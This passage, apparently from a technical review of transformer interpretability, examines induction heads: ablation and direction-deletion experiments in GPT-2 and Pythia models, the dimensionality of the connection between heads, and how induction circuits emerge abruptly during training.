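| Llama 3 70B | 250 | With symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Here performance on the ordinary problems dropped too, perhaps because a model has to copy intermediate results from one step to the next. Removing the top 100 induction heads from Llama 3 70B barely reduced its performance, so it must have many substitutes for them.

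Removing that many heads may also remove some with other functions. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The two groups are mostly distinct, but in most models the leading function-vector heads rank at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Song and colleagues removed roughly the top 5% of heads, so they probably removed some function-vector heads too. Zeroing a head's attention also removes its average output, which later layers may depend on.

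### A community of thirty heads

Wang used the connections selected in the census to look for groups of heads rather than a subspace. The method divides the heads into communities with more internal connections than expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contains all five known induction heads, the previous-token head L4H11, and two of the three main mover heads from the name circuit.

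To find out what this community does, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. (Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, in units called nats.) The intact model's losses were 12.61 and 0.21, for a gain of 12.40. Wang then froze different sets of heads at their average outputs and compared each set with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

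| Heads frozen | Number | Gain removed | Gain removed by random sets (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The five known induction heads don't account for all of the model's copying. The separate effects of freezing L4H11 and freezing the other 24 heads add up to 15.4% of the gain, but freezing all 25 together removes 72.9%. This redundancy could arise if several heads write the same label, so that L4H11 can supply it when the other 24 are frozen, and vice versa.

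A shared subspace would allow this substitution, but separate subspaces could produce the same numbers. For example, L4H11 might supply one set of induction heads and the other writers a second set, with either set able to do most of the copying. The communities don't show which explanation is right, because the method counts links between heads without checking whether the links use the same directions.

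The result holds in some other models, though the larger communities are less selective. In GPT-2 medium, freezing a community of 47 heads removed 93.4% of the gain, while freezing the top five induction heads removed only 4.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, freezing the community removed 97.1%, while freezing the same number of heads outside it removed 2.9%. However, that community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random sets of the same size as the community removed 63.5%, so we can learn little from its result.

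Neurons also contribute. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed less than 1% of the gain, but freezing the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. So if there is a shared subspace, many components write to it.

### Deleting two dimensions

In the last experiment, Wang looked for directions that the whole model shares. For any direction in the stream, we can add up its squared composition scores with the four matrices of every head and with the embedding and output matrices. The directions with the highest totals are the ones that the model's components use most. Wang took the top ten and chose the two with the strongest connection to position relative to their connection to token identity. For GPT-2, Wang measured position using the model's learned position vectors. For the rotary Pythia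 models, Wang estimated it from the average stream vector at each position in sequences of random tokens.

Wang then deleted the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final output. The table also gives the results of deleting the two directions along which the position vectors themselves vary most:

| Model | Gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Gain removed by the main position directions | Their rise in loss |
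|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 31.3% | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 32.1% | 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 87.9% | 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 68.1% | 9.3 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain, so the choice of directions matters. But deleting the chosen directions also harms prediction in general. A loss increase of 1.3 nats makes the correct next token about 3.7 times less likely on average, and an increase of 9.7 nats makes it about 16,000 times less likely. The deletion leaves Pythia-2.8B with a loss of at least 9.7, while guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. The model is therefore nearly useless as a language model, and we expect it to lose most of its other abilities too.

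The effects in GPT-2 are more selective, but they also include damage beyond the loss of induction. In GPT-2 small, freezing the 30-head community removed slightly more of the induction gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats. Losing induction can therefore explain at most about a third of the 1.6-nat increase caused by the deletion.

Wang points out that the GPT-2 models' loss on the first block of random tokens rose by at most 1.1 nats, while their loss on the second block rose nearly to the level of the first. This confirms that copying stopped, but it can't rule out general damage. Even an intact model can't predict random tokens, so it has little accuracy to lose on the first block.

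Part of the damage may come from how Wang removed the two directions, which was to set the stream's components along them to zero. For heads, Wang instead froze outputs at their average, because setting them to zero also removes a constant that later layers depend on, which can exaggerate a head's importance. The same objection applies to the two directions. If the stream has a large constant component along them, removing it also shortens every vector, and Pre-Norm then enlarges everything that remains.

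The start token may cause a further problem in the Pythia models. It always comes first, and Wang's estimate of position includes it. If it has massive activations, as it does in Llama and Qwen, it would dominate the estimate, and the "most positional" directions would mainly distinguish the first token from the rest. Deleting them could disrupt the attention sink that heads use when they find no match. In Pythia-6.9B, one direction in the deleted plane has a cosine of 0.84 with the plane of the two coordinates with the largest activations. Wang did not test this explanation, and it can't be the whole one, because the cosine is only 0.21 in Pythia-2.8B.

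### How many dimensions does the connection need?

When Merullo and colleagues split the previous-token head L4H11 into rank-one parts, no single part dominated its connection to the induction head L5H5. Song and colleagues kept 50 dimensions and found that they were nearly enough for the keys. Wang found that copying fails when two particular dimensions of the stream are deleted. These results don't contradict each other, because copying can require those two dimensions and still require others.

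The difference may arise because the label must identify a token, which takes many dimensions, while the positional signal Wang deleted takes few. This is an inference, and the evidence is stronger for one half of it than for the other.

The half about token identity fits the geometry. Suppose an induction head must pick out one of 100 tokens, each coded as a vector of the same length. In two dimensions the vectors lie on a circle, and even if they are evenly spaced, the correct token's two neighbours score 99.8% as much as it does. For the correct token to get ten times as much attention as each neighbour, its score would have to be almost 1,200. In 50 dimensions, even if the vectors are random, the closest wrong token typically scores only about a third as much as the correct one, so a score of about 3.5 gives the same advantage. An induction head could therefore work well with 50 dimensions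 but hardly at all with two.

*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that three of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position vectors. But in those three dimensions, neighbouring positions are even closer together than the tokens on the circle, so a head that must find exactly the preceding position may also depend on the remaining 10% of the variance.

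Position also enters the circuit at a different point. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that the previous-token head uses position to decide where to attend but passes on a token's identity. Deleting a positional signal could therefore stop the circuit at its first step without affecting the subspace that connects the two heads. In that case, Wang's two dimensions wouldn't measure the size of the connection.

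Pointer arithmetic is the only mechanism in which the earlier head passes on a position. If GPT-2 uses this mechanism, as Olsson and colleagues describe, part of its induction connection could have very few dimensions.

Wang's comparisons give mixed support to the positional half. In Pythia-160M, deleting the two most widely used directions, regardless of their connection to position, removed only 46% of the gain, while deleting the two chosen for that connection removed 95.8%. But in all three GPT-2 models, deleting the main position directions did far less damage than deleting the chosen pair. The Pythia models add no positional information to the stream at the start, yet deleting the chosen pair affected them at least as much as the GPT-2 models. This explanation predicts that the previous-token heads would fail to attend to the preceding token. Wang did not test that prediction, although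 he measured copying.

The best current estimate is therefore that the keys in GPT-2 small need at most about 50 dimensions, and probably many more than two. The limit of 50 depends on the assumption that the induction heads as a group still worked after the edit, not just one or two of them.

### When heads must share their keys

Some architectures force heads to read through the same subspace. In multi-head latent attention, every head in a layer computes its values and the content part of its keys from the same compressed vector. A small separate part of each key carries rotary position. A previous-token label can therefore reach the content part of the keys only through a subspace that all heads in the layer share.

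In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and eight heads per layer. The compressed vector has 128 numbers, while the stream has 512. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, although the three strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10. They suggest that induction heads gather in one layer because the heads' keys and values depend on the same compressed vector.

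They also trained linear classifiers on this vector to test what it contains. In layer 12, one classifier could identify the current token among 32,768 possibilities 73% of the time, compared with 97% from the full stream. Another could place a token in the correct sixteenth of the passage 22% of the time, compared with 37% from the full stream and 6% by chance. The vector therefore contains a lot of information about token identity and less about position, which is consistent with the difference in dimensions suggested above. They did not test whether it contains the identity of the previous token, which an induction head's keys need.

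The clustering is preliminary evidence. It comes from one training run, without a matching model that uses ordinary attention for comparison. The researchers looked for induction heads in short children's stories instead of repeated random tokens, and the five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25.

Song and colleagues' lists show that induction heads can cluster in one layer without a compressed vector. All ten of the induction heads they selected in Falcon-7B are in layer 5. That model doesn't compress its keys, but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In Llama 2 7B, where each head has its own keys, the ten selected heads are spread over layers 6, 7, 8 and 11. Shared keys may therefore explain the clustering, because once they contain previous-token labels, any head in the layer can perform induction by learning a suitable query.

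## How do two layers come to use the same subspace during training?

When the first induction head in a model starts to form, there are no previous-token labels for it to read. Training has to produce both an earlier head that writes these labels into a subspace and a later head that reads them from it, even though neither reduces the model's errors without the other.

The difficulty comes from how gradient descent trains the weights. It calculates each weight's gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a slight change to a weight wouldn't affect the loss, its gradient is zero and the weight doesn't move.

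### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

Suppose an induction circuit works only as well as the product of three numbers: a for writing the label, b for matching it and c for copying the answer to the output. The product should be 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

```
bc (1 − abc)
```

and changes b and c in the same way. If b and c are both 0.01, a moves at a ten-thousandth of the speed it would have if both were 1. If all three were exactly zero, none of them would ever move.

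The table shows how long learning takes when some of the numbers start at 0.01 and the others are fixed at 1 from the beginning:

| Numbers to learn | Time to reach 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Two | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Three | 98 | 1.4 |

The loss falls immediately when the model has one number to learn, but when it has three, they barely change for a long time and then all rise quickly together. The loss can therefore drop suddenly without a sudden cause. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model, with vectors instead of single numbers, to explain why induction heads appear so abruptly.

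### What each layer can learn before the other works

A transformer is less stuck than this example suggests, because attention weights are positive even before training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* shows why this matters, using a task in which the model reads N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must produce that item's label. In "cat 4, dog 7, cat", the answer is 4.

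The researchers simplified the transformer to two attention layers with one head each and a final linear map. All weights start at zero. The data have no preferred directions, so rotating all the items, for example, leaves their distribution unchanged. For D-dimensional items, the model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 when D = 64. Yet the researchers proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training.

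The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating the data doesn't change their distribution, so it can't change the average gradient either. A matrix that no rotation changes must be a multiple of the identity, so each block of the weights can only grow as a multiple of the identity or, for position codes, as a similarly simple matrix. The weights start at zero, which already has this form, and every training step preserves it.

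In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make up an induction head:

- **α** makes each label attend to the item before it.
- **β** makes the final item attend to the label whose retrieved item matches.
- **γ** copies the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers trained only these three and kept the other 16 at zero, learning followed almost the same course but was slightly faster.

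For this three-number model, they proved that γ always emerges first, then β, then α. The time γ needs grows in proportion to N, while the other two need time proportional to N². The proof assumes that all the items, labels and position codes are perpendicular and that the question is always about the last pair. It follows the gradients through three stages:

1. **Output.** Untrained attention is uniform, so the second layer returns the average of all 2N + 1 tokens. The correct label makes up 1/(2N + 1) of this average, so increasing γ already lowers the loss a little. The gradient of γ is proportional to 1/N.
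2. **Matching.** Once γ has grown, attending more to the correct label helps. The first layer is still untrained, so at each position it retrieves the average of all the tokens so far. At the correct label, 1/(2N) of that average is the right item, which is enough for β to start working. The label also receives only about 1/(2N) of the second layer's attention, so the gradient of β is proportional to 1/N².
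3. **Previous-token attention.** While β is zero, nothing reads what the first layer retrieves, so the gradient of α is zero. After β and γ have grown, α has a strong gradient and catches up quickly.

With 50 pairs, the gradient of γ starts at about 0.02, while the gradient of β is only about 0.0002 even after γ has reached 1. Doubling the number of pairs makes the gradient of β about four times smaller, which is why the formation time grows quadratically with the context length.

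In this model, the reader develops before the writer, which is possible because an untrained first layer already writes a blurred version of the label.

However, the simplified transformer avoids part of the coordination problem. It stores a layer's output in new coordinates instead of adding it to the stream, and it copies vectors without transforming them, so the two layers never have to find a common subspace. The theory explains how the layers' attention patterns develop, but not how an OV matrix and a later QK matrix align in an ordinary stream.

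Song and colleagues, who proposed the common bridge hypothesis, also leave open how the shared subspace emerges. The formula for the attention score suggests one possible answer. Let e_t be the embedding of token t, W_OV the earlier head's OV matrix and W_QK the later head's QK matrix. When the current token matches the token before the attended position, the match adds e_tᵀ W_QK W_OV e_t to the score. If a higher score would lower the loss, gradient descent adds multiples of these matrices:

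```
to W_QK:   e_t e_tᵀ W_OVᵀ
to W_OV:   W_QKᵀ e_t e_tᵀ
```

If the embeddings point evenly in all directions, the average of e_t e_tᵀ over many tokens is close to a multiple of the identity. So W_QK gains a copy of W_OVᵀ, and W_OV gains a copy of W_QKᵀ. Real models start with small random weights, so the earlier head already writes into some random subspace, and the later head's keys begin to line up with it.

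This would also give the two heads the same code. The product W_QK W_OV gains a multiple of W_OVᵀ W_OV, which gives every token a positive score with itself. But the calculation covers only the first steps of training and leaves out the other terms in the score. It also treats W_QK as a single matrix, although the model learns it as the product of two matrices.

If this account is right, the random starting weights should influence where the circuit forms. Fittschen and colleagues found this kind of pattern in which heads become induction heads, though they did not compare subspaces. Across three training runs from scratch, 12 different heads became induction heads, and none did so in all three runs. In three other runs that started from the weights of one model already trained on English, only four heads became induction heads, and three of them did so in every run.

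### Alignment and copying appear together

Song and colleagues tracked the alignment between the layers of a two-layer transformer during training. The model had one attention head per layer, no MLPs and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each sequence contained 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, with some tokens much more common than others. A random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice in each sequence, surrounded by unrelated tokens. Every training step used new sequences.

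The researchers also tested the model on segments of 25 tokens, with all tokens equally common. Knowing which tokens are frequent doesn't help on this test, and neither does a rule that works only for shorter segments.

At first, the two-layer model learned only which tokens were common, and its error fell on sequences like those in training but not on unfamiliar ones. Around step 2,000, its error on both kinds of sequence dropped sharply. After 20,000 steps, a one-layer model's predictions still only reproduced the overall token frequencies.

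Two measures of alignment between the layers jumped at the same time. One was the diagonal score of W_QK W_OV, which Song and colleagues also used to find matching pairs of heads in pretrained models. For a 64 × 64 matrix, the score is close to 0 if the entries are random and 7.9 if the matrix is a positive multiple of the identity.

The other was the subspace matching score. It compares the ten directions that the second head's keys use most with the ten directions in which the first head writes most strongly. The score is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces these directions span.

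This score can be high even when two subspaces overlap little. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional stream would score roughly 0.7, and two subspaces that share a single direction would get a perfect score of 1. Song and colleagues therefore also averaged over all ten principal angles, which gives random subspaces a score of about 0.4, and repeated the measurement with 5, 15 and 20 dimensions. The results were similar, so the jump doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

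Models with MLPs, with four layers of four heads, and with eight layers of eight heads showed similar sudden drops in error. The timing doesn't show that alignment caused the drops, though. The copying circuit can't work without alignment, so we would expect alignment and the drops to appear close together whichever part of the circuit developed last.

The variety of the training data also affected whether the model learned the copying rule. In another version of the experiment, the repeated segments came from a fixed pool. Reducing the pool from 1,000 segments to 750 delayed learning, and with fewer than about 740 the model failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools, it memorised the segments instead and did well only on familiar ones. The threshold probably depends on the size of the model and the length of training.

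The product example suggests why memorising gets in the way. Every gradient there contains the factor 1 − abc, the remaining error. If the model has already removed most of the error by memorising, little is left to drive the growth of the circuit. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports a related delay in transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends on the one before it. The models first learned how common each token was in the sequence, and this simpler solution seemed to delay their rapid switch to a better one that used pairs of tokens.

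### A task with nothing to memorise

To study the circuit without this complication, Gonon and colleagues designed a matching task called Gaussian Match-and-Copy. Every token in the context is an independent random vector. The last token, the query, is a noisy transformed version of an earlier token, and the model must predict a transformed version of the token that followed the earlier one. The context vectors all have the same distribution, so the model can identify the matching token only by its correlation with the query.

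Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and used contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. The loss again stayed flat, dropped suddenly and levelled off. The scores for previous-token and induction attention followed the same pattern, but rose to nearly 1. Poor training settings delayed the drop or prevented learning, but every model that solved the task had both kinds of head.

The heads also worked on a different kind of data, images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. The researchers froze the attention layers of a trained model and trained only new input and output maps, and the model quickly learned to label the characters. The new input map presumably placed the images' features in subspaces that the frozen heads already read from.

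In a simplified attention model, under certain technical conditions, if gradient descent brings the training loss to zero, the weights provably keep growing slowly and their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution. For weights of a given size, this solution makes the smallest gap between the correct token's score and a rival's as large as possible. As the weights grow, every gap widens and attention becomes more focused. A wide gap also protects a head from circuit collapse. But the proof assumes that training succeeds, so it describes the end of training and doesn't explain how the two layers get past the initial plateau.

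### The abrupt change in language models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues had already found an abrupt change in language models during training. They studied 34 transformers and measured in-context learning, or how much a model's predictions improve with more preceding text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump, but none of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

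Correlation in time is limited evidence, especially since most of these models were trained on the same text in the same order. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model is also inconclusive. It shows that the model now depends on the head, but not that the head's formation gave the model the ability.

Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed how easily the circuit could form. In their "smeared key" design, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

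```
new key at j  =  s × (key at j)  +  (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)
```

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head, which lets a head match the previous token without a label from an earlier layer. With this change, in-context learning developed even in one-layer models, and earlier than usual in deeper ones. This is good evidence that the need for composition delays in-context learning in small models. Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence weaker for large models, because the change made less difference there.

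*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) confirms that model size has little effect on when induction heads form. A simple equation predicts the timing from the batch size (how much text the model processes per training step) and the context size. Whether the heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the data and how reliably the first token predicts the second.

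The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens does not hold for all models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates induction to about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and about 10 billion in OLMo 1B. In much smaller training runs by Fittschen and colleagues, models trained from scratch formed induction heads after 15 to 30 million words. Differences in batch size may explain part of this range, since a model trained with larger batches processes more text in the same number of steps.

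The circuit also keeps changing after it forms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tests every head at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). In OLMoE, the two heads that were most selective for induction at first fell from 165 and 156 times above baseline to 3 and 1 times by the end of training. One of the two leading heads in Pythia 1B also declined sharply. Other heads took over the function, but we don't know whether they read the same subspace as the old ones.

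Checkpoints are often too far apart to show which change comes first. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a new training run of Pythia-14M, a small model, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The researchers slightly perturbed the weights and measured how closely the losses on different tokens varied together. The heads that became induction heads began to attend to the right positions just before the losses on repeated groups of tokens began to vary together more closely. This result relates attention to the loss, but it doesn't show when the subspaces aligned.

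### Heads couple early and separate later

Wang measured alignment directly, using composition scores for all pairs of heads at several checkpoints of two Pythia models. The table gives the percentages of pairs at least two standard deviations above and below chance:

| Model | Step | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
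| Pythia-160M | 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| | 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| | 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| | 143,000 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| | 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 46 / 9 |
| | 143,000 | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |

Most K- and Q-composition pairs were above chance by step 1,000. Avoidance developed mostly after step 1,000 and kept growing, although it had already begun for V-composition in the smaller model. Wang could confirm the starting point only for the smaller model, because the public step-0 file for Pythia-2.8B mistakenly contains the finished model's weights.

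Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens, well before induction appeared in Pythia 1B. If the timing is similar across sizes, widespread coupling develops before the induction circuit.

This early coupling involves most pairs of heads, so it is probably not the specific connection that induction needs. A simpler explanation is that many heads first learn to use the same few prominent directions, such as those that the token embeddings use most. The heads could then start using different directions as they take on different functions, which would produce the later avoidance. Wang's percentages describe all the pairs together, so testing this explanation would require following individual subspaces through training.

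### Is alignment the slow step?

Singh and colleagues came closest to answering this question by supplying parts of the circuit from the start of training. Their two-layer models were given two labeled handwritten characters, then a third of the same kind as one of them, and had to output the third one's label. An ordinary model first learned to pick one of the two labels at random, which gave 50% accuracy, and then improved rapidly to nearly 100%.

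To see what caused the plateau, they studied a model with a single second-layer head and fixed different parts of its computation at their ideal values:

| Supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The first layer's full output, kept separate from the rest of the stream | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
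| Copying from the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
| Everything needed for the match | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the first layer's label, the second layer's match and the copying step slow each other's development during training. Earlier work had often treated copying as easy. Adding more kinds of character to the training data slows matching, while adding more labels to the data slows copying.

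The experiment doesn't show which part must form first. The order in which output, matching and previous-token attention form comes from the theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, which depends on its own assumptions.

Two rows of the table are relevant to alignment. Supplying only the previous-token attention made little difference, but also supplying a cleanly separated label shortened the drop considerably. The researchers added the label and the separation together, so we can't tell which one helped. When they supplied both the first layer and the copying step, the second-layer head still had to find the label's subspace and learn to match it, but it did so without a clear plateau. Finding a subspace therefore doesn't seem slow when the label is already clean and the output already works. It may still be slow in ordinary training, where the label is faint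 at first and overlaps with everything else in the stream.

The smeared-key experiment can't settle this either. It removes the need for a previous-token head, a label and a shared subspace all at once, so the delay could have come from needing any of them.

Having several heads speeds up learning. When Singh and colleagues trained models with only one active head in the second layer, every head they tried eventually solved the task, but more slowly than the full model. Extra heads might provide more chances of a favourable starting alignment. They might also help each other, because previous-token heads and induction heads were not matched one to one in the trained network. Each of the three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads by itself.

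The role of Pre-Norm is also unclear. Menary and colleagues suggested that the shape it gives to a head's messages might help circuits form. Circuits can form without it, since the models in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* learned induction without normalising the stream at all. Song and colleagues' models, which normalise the stream before attention, also learned induction, but neither study compared how quickly the same model learns with and without Pre-Norm.
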